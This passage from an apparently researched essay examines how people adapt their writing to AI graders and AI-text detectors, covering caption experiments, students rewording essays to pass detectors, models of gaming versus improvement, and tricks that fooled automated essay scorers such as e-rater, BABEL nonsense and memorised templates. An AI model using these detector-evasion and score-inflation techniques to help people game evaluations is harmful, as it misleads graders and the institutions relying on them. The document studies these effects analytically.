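| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |

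People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones in less time. They saved time by pasting text, which Almog and colleagues used as a sign of outside help, including help from chatbots. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it. When the analysis separated the two kinds, the groups no longer differed in time, but people who expected ChatGPT still wrote longer captions of both kinds.

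The doubling in pasting is less solid than 4,160 captions might suggest, because a few people did most of the pasting. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they produced roughly three-quarters of the captions with pasted text. About ten extra people who paste every time could produce the whole gap between the groups. The direction of the gap still makes sense, though. Almog and colleagues suggest that people expect a human judge to think less of AI help, and they cite a study in which evaluators of applications to nonprofits marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

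The evidence on quality is mixed. ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for ChatGPT, while human graders gave them slightly higher grades, mainly because they liked pasted captions and this group had more of them. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation depending on the grader and the prompt.

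Comparing captions at equal length is debatable, because the choice of judge changed how much people wrote, and longer captions often include more of what is in the picture. Holding length fixed removes any benefit of that extra detail. The captions written for ChatGPT might satisfy an employer who wants full descriptions, but an employer who pays by the word would have reason to object to them.

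The writers may also have misjudged the human graders and lost points as a result. Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept captions short for a human judge because they thought a human would prefer concise ones. But captions that were 100 characters longer scored about one point higher with the human graders and only half a point higher with ChatGPT.

### Why the bonus depended on rank

One simple explanation for the lower quality would be that people think ChatGPT is an easy grader. If a caption earned a dollar for scoring at least 7, and writers believed ChatGPT adds two points to every score, they could put in less effort and still expect the dollar.

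Almog and colleagues ruled this out by basing the bonus on rank and paying it to the top 30%. If ChatGPT adds two points to every caption, the order stays the same, so a writer who puts in less effort falls behind just as quickly with a lenient grader as with a harsh one. An earlier pilot, which paid for any caption that met a fixed standard, gave similar results, so leniency probably matters little under either payment scheme.

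Writers paid by rank may still have held other beliefs about ChatGPT. If they thought it could not distinguish a careful caption from a careless one, they would not have expected extra care to improve their chances. They may also have thought it would rate longer text higher.

People may also take more care when they want another person to think well of their work, whatever that person's tastes. Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. The average answer was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. An exploratory result from Goergen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since people who expected an AI assessor also said they would put less effort into the task. If this is the reason, removing an evaluator's preferences would not make people take more care again.

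### AI detectors push the other way

To catch cheating, schools and universities use AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text. AI evaluators often favor model-written prose, as the résumé experiments showed, but detectors flag prose that resembles it. A student whose school uses both has reason to write like a model to get a better score, but also to avoid doing so in case the detector flags the work.

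Techdirt (2026) published a parent's account of a child who had written an essay and then spent an afternoon trying to satisfy a detector, removing words and testing sentences one at a time. The child replaced "devoid" with "without", for example. The parent thought the child had learned to use simpler words and to avoid sounding too good. The child used the detector's feedback to adapt to what it actually penalized, and in the parent's view this made honest work worse.

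Dadland Maye, who has taught writing at several universities, has reported similar behavior among students. Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* summarizes these cases and describes strong writers who toned down their style, studied how detectors work, or began using AI to avoid a false accusation. A detector can therefore increase the AI use it is supposed to discourage.

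Anecdotes cannot show how common this is, but surveys show that many students fear being falsely accused of using AI. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of more than 2,300 students at 160 British universities, in which 75% of those who use AI felt some stress about a false accusation. Studiosity, a student support company, commissioned the poll, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) reports that students on Reddit discuss detectors more often than teachers do (31.9% versus 20.4%), and that many worry about accusations nobody has made yet. However, students who fear detectors may not change how they write.

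In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tried to measure directly how writing changes when people expect a model to judge it. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half of them saw a notice that a detector would analyze the result. The notice made no measurable difference to vocabulary, sentence structure or reliance on the chatbot. Both groups mostly copied the chatbot's text, and on a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978.

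Tabach asked 251 judges which of two pieces a human had written, and they chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach's statistical test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, but the choices involve only 41 texts, so a few unusually natural pieces could have produced the difference.

This is weak evidence that detectors leave writing unchanged, because the writers had nothing to lose. By comparison, Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced plagiarism software together with penalties. In a University of Botswana study, a warning about the software reduced plagiarism only from 20.5% to 16.2%. Tabach's writers also had no clear idea of what a detector looks for, whereas students know how to avoid plagiarism.

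### Words that writers learned to avoid

Published writing provides evidence on a much larger scale, though mostly of writers trying to avoid readers' suspicion rather than a program's verdict. In March and April 2024, researchers named several words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted such words in about 1.3 million abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. "Delve" and "intricate" became rarer soon after researchers named them. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors but looks less suspicious, kept becoming more common.

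Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were editing out the notorious words while still using AI. Other researchers attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o. The timing slightly favors Geng and Trotta, because the decline began about a month before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But developers could also have adjusted their models after reading the same lists. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found a similar rise and fall in words associated with AI and also considers whether the models had changed.

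Writers seem to remove only the signs of AI writing that they have noticed or heard of. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" continued to become rarer in abstracts, and the conference papers show the same trend. Given one conference paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, a statistical model that considered only 157 grammatical words, such as "of" and "is", would pick the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% in the same test around 2014. AI may not be the only cause, since some of the changes in word choice began before authors could have used ChatGPT.

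Well-known signs of AI writing do not always disappear. Many people regard the em dash as one, yet *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of medical preprints with an em dash in their discussion section rose by about 7 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Authors who declared AI use were more likely to include one. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports a broader reversal, in which writing became more model-like in early 2023 and then moved partly back from late 2023. It attributes this to writers avoiding a stigmatized style, but a change in the models' own style could produce a similar pattern.

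In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) had people edit a news article to read more convincingly as human writing. Each person passed the edited text to the next, who had to distinguish it from an imagined AI that had already learned the earlier tricks. People kept finding changes that they thought worked. But the vocabulary narrowed, as in the parent's story, and did so steadily from one editor to the next. Sentence complexity showed no consistent change. The participants were following instructions, so the experiment shows what deliberately avoiding AI-sounding prose can do to writing, but not how often people do it.

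Simplifying one's vocabulary may not prevent a text from being flagged as AI-written. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing, from a set of 135,389 pairs of texts. The share of human-written texts wrongly attributed to AI ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. The same edits made a text look more like AI to some detectors and less like AI to others. A student who can test drafts on the school's own detector may learn how to pass it, but general advice about avoiding detection could easily make a text more likely to be flagged.

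### Whether the effects would last

The best experiments on adaptation are short and mostly online. Nearly all of Goergen and colleagues' participants, and all of Almog and colleagues', came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Writing a caption took about a minute and a half, and nobody's career depended on it. When a university place is at stake, people have more reason to adapt to an AI, but they also prepare harder for a human judge, so the difference between how they act for an AI and for a human could be larger or smaller than in these experiments.

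The technology has also changed since the caption experiment, which used GPT-4o in November 2024. Participants acted on their impression of ChatGPT at the time. The belief that AI is logical and unfeeling may weaken as people have more personal conversations with chatbots, and applicants might then emphasize warmth or creativity. The prediction that people will keep adapting to AI judges is therefore safer than any prediction about how they will adapt.

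So far, there is little evidence that familiarity with AI weakens the effect. In their representative US sample, Goergen and colleagues found that the size of the effect did not reliably vary with how much people knew about AI, how often they used it or how they felt about it. Younger people did adapt more than older people. But using a chatbot every day is different from being scored by one, and none of these experiments scored people repeatedly over months.

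Such feedback could reduce adaptation based on mistaken guesses while increasing adaptation to what the evaluator actually rewards. An applicant who learned that analytical answers do not score any higher would have little reason to keep giving them. The applicant would also learn from the same scores what the evaluator does reward, if it has any preferences.

How quickly people change their work depends on who can see the scores. Students can run an essay through a chatbot or a public detector as often as they need to, but rejected job applicants usually aren't told why. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which require employers to disclose AI assessment, will make more applicants aware that a model is assessing them. What the notices say about the model's criteria will influence which beliefs about it applicants act on.

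## How gaming an evaluator differs from improving the work

The third premise is that much of people's adaptation is gaming rather than improvement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines gaming as raising a score without raising the underlying quality. Improvement raises the score by raising quality.

Both definitions concern results, not motives. A student who cares only about the grade still improves the essay if the changes make it better. Adding bullet points for the grader is gaming if they don't help readers, even if the student believes they do.

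According to *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, much work in computer science treated every response to a decision rule as manipulation, and only more recent work considered that people may be trying to improve.

### A test for a single edit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give a formal test for changes to a scientific paper. V(x) is the merit that a consensus of expert, responsible human reviewers would see in the text x, and f(x) is the AI reviewer's score. An edit that turns x into x′ is merit-preserving if

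|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that allows for the noise in human reviewing. The edit games the evaluator if it meets this condition and f(x′) is still clearly higher than f(x). Suppose ε is 0.2 on a ten-point scale. An edit that moves the human rating from 5.0 to 5.1 and the AI rating from 4 to 6 is gaming. An edit that moves both from 5 to 6 is not.

Many edits do some of both. Apart from random error,

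change in score = change in quality + change in the reward from preference.

If a rewrite raises quality by 0.5 and the score by 2, then 0.5 of the gain is improvement and 1.5 is gaming. The formal test misses this mixture because quality, V, has changed by more than ε. For the same reason, it misses an edit that raises the score while making the paper much worse, which is the most harmful kind of gaming. Li and colleagues had a practical reason to leave out such edits, since human experts still review papers alongside AI and an author would not want to lose points with them.

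Reviewers often disagree, and a large ε can hide real progress. Ten edits that each add 0.1 to quality would all count as merit-preserving, although together they add a full point. Comparing the first draft with the last and averaging over many readers reduces this problem.

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, make a similar distinction for people's attributes. They call a feature causal if changing it changes whether the person is qualified. In their hiring example, education and computer skills are causal, while previous salary and self-reported years of coding are not. Learning a new computer skill is therefore improvement, while reporting three years of coding as five is gaming. The paper also assumes that the same effort changes the non-causal features in this example twice as much as the causal ones, because real improvement is usually harder than manipulation.

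### How people divide their effort

How much gaming people do depends on what else they could do with the time. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Those actions produce features, such as test answers or homework, which a rule turns into a score. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort behind them. The person divides their effort to get the highest score, and the designer tries to choose a rule that makes the valuable kind of effort the best way to get it.

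In the simplest case, a student has ten hours to prepare for an essay test that an AI evaluator will grade. An hour of study adds 1 point of quality and 1 point of score. An hour spent learning phrases that the evaluator favors adds no quality but 1.5 points of score. If the student studies for s hours and spends the rest on phrases, then

quality = s

score = s + 1.5 × (10 − s) = 15 − 0.5s.

Every hour of study lowers the student's score by half a point, so the best choice is not to study at all. If the phrases earn only 0.75 points an hour, the score becomes 7.5 + 0.25s, and the best choice is to study for all ten hours.

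| How the student spends ten hours | Quality | Score if phrases earn 1.5 | Score if phrases earn 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five hours on each | 5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| Phrases only | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Study adds 1 point an hour, so the student gains more from phrases only when they add more than that. When phrases add less, the evaluator still rewards them, but this student has no reason to exploit that preference. Premise 1 can therefore be true of an evaluator that causes no gaming.

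When phrases earn 1.5 times as much as study for the same time, a higher pass mark or a different grading curve would not help. Forty minutes of phrases earn as much as an hour of study, leaving 20 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher features will get people to choose one kind of effort if they can replace it with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any feature.

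Students differ in how much they gain from study. A weaker student whose hour of study adds only 0.6 points would still choose the phrases, which add 0.75. The students who most need to learn may therefore have the strongest reason to game the evaluator.

The student may also run out of useful phrases to learn. If two hours are enough to learn them all, the student will spend two hours on phrases and eight on study, for a score of 11 and a quality of 8. A chatbot could insert the same phrases in ten minutes, so the student could study for nearly all ten hours and still get the 3 extra points. Gaming that takes a lot of time reduces learning, while quick gaming mainly makes scores misleading, especially when some students do it and others don't.

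A teacher who uses more than one measure can sometimes make studying the best choice even when cheating raises each mark faster. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of study earns 2. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of study still earns 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying earns only 1.5.

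This stops working if dishonesty becomes easy enough. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, a student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each. No weighting of the two marks would make study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if some scoring rule can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping an evaluator's rule secret would prevent gaming for long. People can learn about the rule by watching the evaluator's decisions, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage over everyone else. If no effort could influence an evaluator, people couldn't game it, but it would also give them no reason to improve.

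The model assumes that people know how their effort affects the score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people with incomplete information about the scoring rule. They can lose points by acting on mistaken beliefs. A student who thinks phrases earn 1.5 points an hour when they earn 0.75 will spend ten hours on them and score 7.5 instead of 10. The applicants who described themselves as more analytical for an AI may have made a similar mistake, since nobody showed that the AI rewarded such descriptions.

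### Goodhart's law and washback

The British economist Charles Goodhart warned more generally, in a 1975 article on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone tries to use it for control (cited in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's law is now better known in a shorter form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

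In the ten-hour example, if only half the class knows about the 1.5-point phrases, that half scores 15 with a quality of 0, while the other half scores 10 with a quality of 10. The scores therefore rank the worse group higher. When phrases earn 0.75 points, the students aim at the score just as hard, but it remains a good measure of quality. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and whether it takes hold depends on how many points the phrases earn compared with real improvements.

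Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from its goal. Essay length, which tends to go along with higher human scores, can illustrate them all:

- **Regressional:** A school that selects the longest essays also selects some writers who are merely wordy, even if nobody has adapted.
- **Extremal:** A link between length and quality among essays of 300 to 600 words may not hold at 5,000 words.
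- **Causal:** If the school makes everyone write 800 words, length no longer reflects how much each student has to say.
- **Adversarial:** Students who want a higher grade pad their essays.

Gaming is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which people pursue their own goals. Alison Wolf applies the law to examinations and writes that people, unlike beams, "do not simply lie there when they are being measured".

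Gaming also wastes people's effort. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) includes this effort in a mathematical model of scoring and finds that statisticians who ignore it choose a rule that is worse for society.

Specialists in language testing call the effect of a test on teaching and learning "washback". *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025) cites several studies of it, including one in which people who retook a test changed how they prepared to raise their scores. Washback can be good or bad. A new speaking test may lead teachers to spend more time on conversation or to drill students in stock answers.

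Washback includes losses that the gaming test does not detect. Suppose a school drops poetry to make time for the kind of essay on the state test. The students' essays get better, so their higher scores reflect real improvement, but the students no longer learn to read poems. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of these, which are teachers working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Dropping poetry is reallocation, and whether it does harm depends on the value of what the school gave up.

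Companies that run machine-scored tests also have to deal with washback. Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, on its PTE Academic English test, says that understanding how test-takers prepare is important to protecting the test. It also says that Pearson wants to keep human experts involved in scoring.

### Keywords, clarity and templates

An applicant who knows the programming language Python adds it to their résumé after seeing that a job advertisement asks for it. The edit improves the résumé as evidence of the applicant's fitness for the job, although it can look like gaming because the applicant is no better at the job than before. Both the evaluator's score and a competent recruiter's rating would rise, because the new résumé contains a relevant fact that the old one left out.

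Suppose the résumé already described several projects in Python, and the applicant adds "Python programming" only because the evaluator gives extra credit for the exact words in the advertisement. A recruiter learns nothing new, so by the formal test this is gaming. But if the evaluator had underrated the applicant, the edit makes the score more accurate. The same is true when someone removes unusual phrasing to avoid an unfair penalty. Calling an edit gaming explains where the extra points came from, but whether they did any harm also depends on whether the original score was too low.

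Rewriting for clarity improves the work on a writing test. Scientific papers are more complicated because reviewers may rate presentation separately from soundness, which is whether the methods and evidence support the claims. A clearer paper deserves a higher presentation score. It may also deserve a higher soundness score if reviewers had misunderstood the method, but rewording can't fix a badly designed experiment. When Li and colleagues had a model reword only the abstracts of papers, AI reviewers' soundness scores rose more than their presentation scores. The abstracts' measured fluency did not increase, so smoother prose doesn't seem to explain the gain.

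Memorized text is the hardest case, because the test is supposed to measure a person's skill and the text may not reveal it. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test-takers with weak English who memorize templates to fool an automated essay scorer. A template might begin with "The question of whether", leave a gap for the topic, and continue with "has long divided public opinion". A student who recites this for the first time shows a good memory, and an evaluator that treats it as a sign of fluent English will give too high a score. After a year of practice, the same student may understand the grammar, adapt the sentence to a new argument and use it in a letter. The sentence is then fair evidence of ability, even when the student writes it exactly as memorized.

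Comparing texts cannot separate the beginner from the practiced student, and a human reader who has never seen the template may be fooled too. For a test of skill, V therefore has to stand for the judgment of people who know what the student can do. One practical check is to set a task that the template doesn't fit. The practiced student's skill would transfer to the new task, but the memorized sentence alone would not help much. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a related idea from research on testing, which distinguishes activities that transfer across forms of evaluation from those that don't.

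Pearson announced that from August 2025 it would use AI alongside human experts to better detect copied or unoriginal responses on its test. This should make templates less effective. But memorizing whole sentences can be an early stage of learning a language, so a strict detector may also penalize students who are still learning to use them well.

### What changes when the judge is a model

People have always written for teachers, editors and referees, and the effort model applies to these human judges too. A student who adds Latin quotations because a teacher loves them is gaming the teacher, while a writer who revises for a demanding editor usually improves. Gaming is older than AI evaluators, but they could still change how much of it people do by changing the effort it takes and the reward it brings.

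A teacher's fondness for Latin affects only that teacher's students, but one automated system can grade most of the essays in a state, as in New Jersey. Suppose it takes 100 hours to work out what a grader rewards. For a class of 25, that is four hours per student, which they might as well spend studying. If 100,000 students share the answer, it is less than four seconds each. A tutoring company or the maker of a popular video can work out the answer once and share it with everyone.

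A model also applies the same preferences to every piece of work, whereas human scoring often involves several markers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, the responses from a single test that need human scoring go to different markers. A student who knew one marker's favorite phrases would gain little, because that marker might score only one of the student's answers or none.

The difference between human and AI evaluators is one of degree. Pearson's human markers use the same rating scales as its AI, and people who share a rubric and training will share some preferences. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single evaluator gives everyone one big target, but argue that having several does not always discourage gaming, since an applicant may choose one employer's system and concentrate on gaming it.

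The biggest change may be that people can test their drafts. A chatbot will grade 20 versions of an essay in an afternoon, which no teacher will do, and Li and colleagues needed only about five minutes and $1 to optimize a paper's abstract. A writer can generate several versions and keep the one with the highest score, without knowing what the evaluator rewards. The writer doesn't even need access to the same evaluator, because rewordings that score higher with one model often score higher with another. If the versions differ only in wording, any lasting gain in score probably comes from the evaluator's preferences.

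Easily available feedback can also help people improve. A student who asks why a draft scored badly may learn that a claim lacks evidence, and then find some. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, three OpenAI models advised imaginary people on how to divide their effort, with 1,000 people in each of five settings, such as hiring and loan applications. The models did not know the scoring rule, but on average their advice raised both scores and real qualifications. In most settings, the gains were about as large as those from the theoretical best response.

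These results are weak evidence of how real people would use such advice. The simulated people followed it exactly, and in two of the five settings every feature they could change was causal, so gaming was impossible. A student with a deadline can accept a suggested rewording in seconds, while finding better evidence may take hours.

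## Essay scoring and students who write for the machine

Essay scoring has the longest record of machines judging people's work. Ellis Page, who built the first system in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not measure good writing directly. He called a quality he wanted to measure a "trin", or intrinsic variable, and the countable feature that stood in for it a "prox". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of diction. A computer cannot determine whether a word is apt, but it can calculate the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words. This share is a rough guide to diction because students with better diction probably use more uncommon words.

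### How feature-based scorers work

The best-studied successor to Page's system is e-rater, which belongs to ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL and the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features it measures. They include errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, the sophistication of the vocabulary, the length of the words, the variety of the sentences, and the essay's organization and development. A formula adds them up:

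score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ.

Each f is a feature and each b is a weight. A computer chooses the weights that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the scores human raters gave a large collection of essays.

The weights come from ordinary essays, so they do not show what happens when a student changes a feature on purpose. Perelman compares the features to a wall of books in a house, which usually means the owner reads a lot, but interior decorators also buy books by the foot.

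Two of the formula's features together reflect essay length. ETS defines organization as the number of structural parts and development as their average length, so multiplying them gives roughly the essay's length. If an essay has five parts of 80 words each, adding a sixth of the same length raises the organization score even if it only repeats the fifth.

The topic of the essay matters much less. ETS compared a version of e-rater that used topic vocabulary with a generic version that did not. On GRE essays about a general issue, the generic version's scores correlated at 0.79 with one human rater's scores, and the topic-vocabulary version's at 0.80. Two human raters' scores correlated at only 0.74. A formula can agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does because fatigue and carelessness don't affect its scores. ETS adopted the generic version for the GRE because it could score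 new topics without retraining.

### Attempts to fool the scorers

Those results came from ordinary essays. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) looked for ways e-rater might go wrong if it were the only scorer. According to ETS, 27 people, including linguistics professors, students and specialists in writing tests, read a description of how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it looked for, and then wrote 63 essays. They intended most of the essays to score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers who did not know the writers' intentions also scored each essay, and their average served as the standard.

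The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Of the 30 essays meant to get too high a score from e-rater, 26 did, and e-rater scored 20 of those at least a point above the human readers' average on the six-point scale. Of the 24 meant to score too low, only 10 did. Repeating paragraphs several times worked best. Rambling or illogical essays also did well if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Across all 63 essays, e-rater came within a point of a human reader about 65% of the time, while the two human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time.

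These writers were experts with inside information, so their success rate is weak evidence of how ordinary students would do. But ETS learned from them, and *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

Students in Utah, where machines alone graded the state tests, found the same trick for themselves. Ravitch (2018), in *Robo Grading Student Essays Is Garbage*, quotes an assessment official there. Some students wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a five-paragraph essay, which scored well. One student filled a page with the letter "b" and also got a good score. These are anecdotes, but the official had no obvious reason to make the state's own test look bad.

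Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, went further in 2014, when he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator over four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. A typical clause is "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". They submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored them. All of them got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the program's limit of 1,000.

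In response, Cahill and colleagues at ETS trained a program on BABEL essays and real ones, and it told them apart without error. When they ran it on 434,656 answers from real tests, it flagged 76, all of which human experts had already given the lowest score or judged impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector was unnecessary because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He saw a greater danger in students memorizing long words and learning to inflate their prose, which the detector would miss. Even the newer e-rater gave most BABEL essays on some English-proficiency and teacher-training tasks a 4 or a 5 before the flag was applied. The experiment convincingly shows that e-rater did not check whether an essay made sense. It does not show whether students can benefit from this, since human raters must also accept what they write.

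In a 2014 experiment by Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni, which Cahill and colleagues summarize, a computer replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, an edit that a student could make. The e-rater score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A student who had memorized a list of impressive words could use more, though some of the sentences would probably be odd.

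Higgins and Heilman turned such trials into a general method in 2014. As Cahill and colleagues describe it, a researcher takes real answers, uses a computer to apply one gaming strategy to them, and scores them again. The change in score measures how susceptible the scorer is to that strategy. Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source programs for scoring short answers. They lengthened the answers, reused words from the question, and inserted general academic words. Susceptibility varied greatly between the programs, and a program's design alone did not predict it. The method takes little effort and tests one strategy at a time, but a student would usually apply the strategy more skillfully than a computer does.

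Scorers based on neural networks, which learn their own features, had different weaknesses. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) examined two research models trained on American school essays. One model needed on average only 31% of an essay's words to come within a point of the essay's original score, and the other needed about half. The order of those words hardly mattered, and adding false statements raised the score. But rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered it, so Perelman's advice for beating e-rater would have hurt a student's score with these models.

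### Memorized essays

Real test-takers rarely submit nonsense and are more likely to memorize good English that fits almost any question, which researchers call shell language. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) treats shell language as a way to lengthen an answer without showing more of the skill being tested. Test-preparation teachers openly teach this method. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes* explains that a health argument can support an answer to almost any question, so a teacher can give students a ready-made topic sentence about physical health with a gap for the subject.

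The first large sign that writing for the machine worked came from the GRE. ETS found that e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. Data from 2009 and 2010 showed the same gap of 0.45 points, but essays from India, Japan, Korea and Taiwan showed almost none. ETS's researchers suspected the cause was Chinese coaching schools that had students memorize large chunks of generic, correct text. Human raters mark such text down as partly off topic, but e-rater could not recognize it.

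Memorization probably explains a good part of the gap, but the way e-rater scores grammar and length may also contribute. Perelman points out that e-rater's classroom version catches only about 40% of errors with "a" and "the", which are common among Mandarin speakers. ETS's own expert raters also concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and overvalued length, and the Chinese essays were longer than average. These flaws probably don't explain the whole gap, because Taiwanese students also speak Mandarin and presumably make similar errors, but their issue essays showed no such gap. The gap was also smaller on the GRE's other task, which asks students to criticize a particular argument and leaves less room for generic text.

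More recently, Samant and colleagues found forums, influencers and companies offering essay templates for Pearson's PTE. One template is more than 200 words long and leaves the student only a few short gaps to fill. The researchers, most of whom work at Pearson, set out to automatically detect essays built from such templates.

Pearson's detector compares each answer with the wording of the question and with a list of known templates, which are broken into smaller pieces because test-takers mix them. It then counts the words that match neither and treats these as the student's own. A classifier uses the counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. In a test on 106 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that human experts had labeled as heavily templated and none of the other 51. Pearson chose this cautious setting because an honest person who is falsely accused could lose a visa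 or a university place.

Human readers also found templates hard to detect. Two of them judged 4,000 answers and agreed 77% of the time on whether an answer contained any templating. Raters often give the writer the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognize it only after reading nearly the same words in several other essays, so a machine with a good list of templates has an advantage here.

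After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that people had given up templates, so they looked at recent answers and social media. Influencers were telling followers that the "algorithm had changed", and test-takers had moved to new templates. When Pearson expanded its list and released an updated model, detections jumped and then declined again. The same thing happened after each release.

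This is some of the best evidence that people adapt to automated scoring, because the test matters to them and their behavior recurs over months and changes when the scoring changes. Pearson has kept the rates and dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many test-takers use templates. Some of the decline could also have come from people who stopped using them. Samant and colleagues noticed that online videos increasingly warned that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that students had to address the question and write correct English in the gaps. If students follow that advice, the detector has pushed some of them from gaming the test toward improving their writing.

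### How test providers changed their scoring

ETS relied more on human readers than on detection. After it found the gap for Chinese test-takers, it decided to use e-rater on the GRE only to check the human score. If the two scores differed by half a point or less, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. Its researchers expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to still need more than one human reading. ETS also developed software to find passages that closely resemble another test-taker's.

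Under this arrangement, a student gains nothing from a high e-rater score alone. The rule seems to have changed later. According to ETS's website in 2020, as quoted by Perelman, the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. A BABEL essay would still fail, because the human score would be far from e-rater's. Memorized text is more likely to work. If the limit on disagreement was still half a point, an essay that got 3.3 from a person and 3.75 from e-rater would receive the average, about 0.2 points above the human score.

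### Have language models fixed the problem?

A scorer built on a large language model can consider what an answer means, so the crudest tricks should stop working. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested this on a situational judgment test, in which students explain how they would handle a problem at work or in a group. Models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for specific behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A formula fitted to human ratings then converts these into a score from 1 to 5. Spelling and style are not supposed to affect the score.

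Walsh and Ivan ran three experiments on 545 real answers spread across the range of scores. The first added text that contributed little or nothing. The second introduced random spelling errors or had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English. The third paired answers with the wrong questions. The effect size, d, is the change in the average score, measured in standard deviations.

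| Change to the answers | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
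| Rewritten at a college reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition was the best trick against e-rater in 2001, but it now lowers the score. This progress is recent. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which repeating the text raised scores from an earlier kind of neural scorer by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and had no effect on scores.

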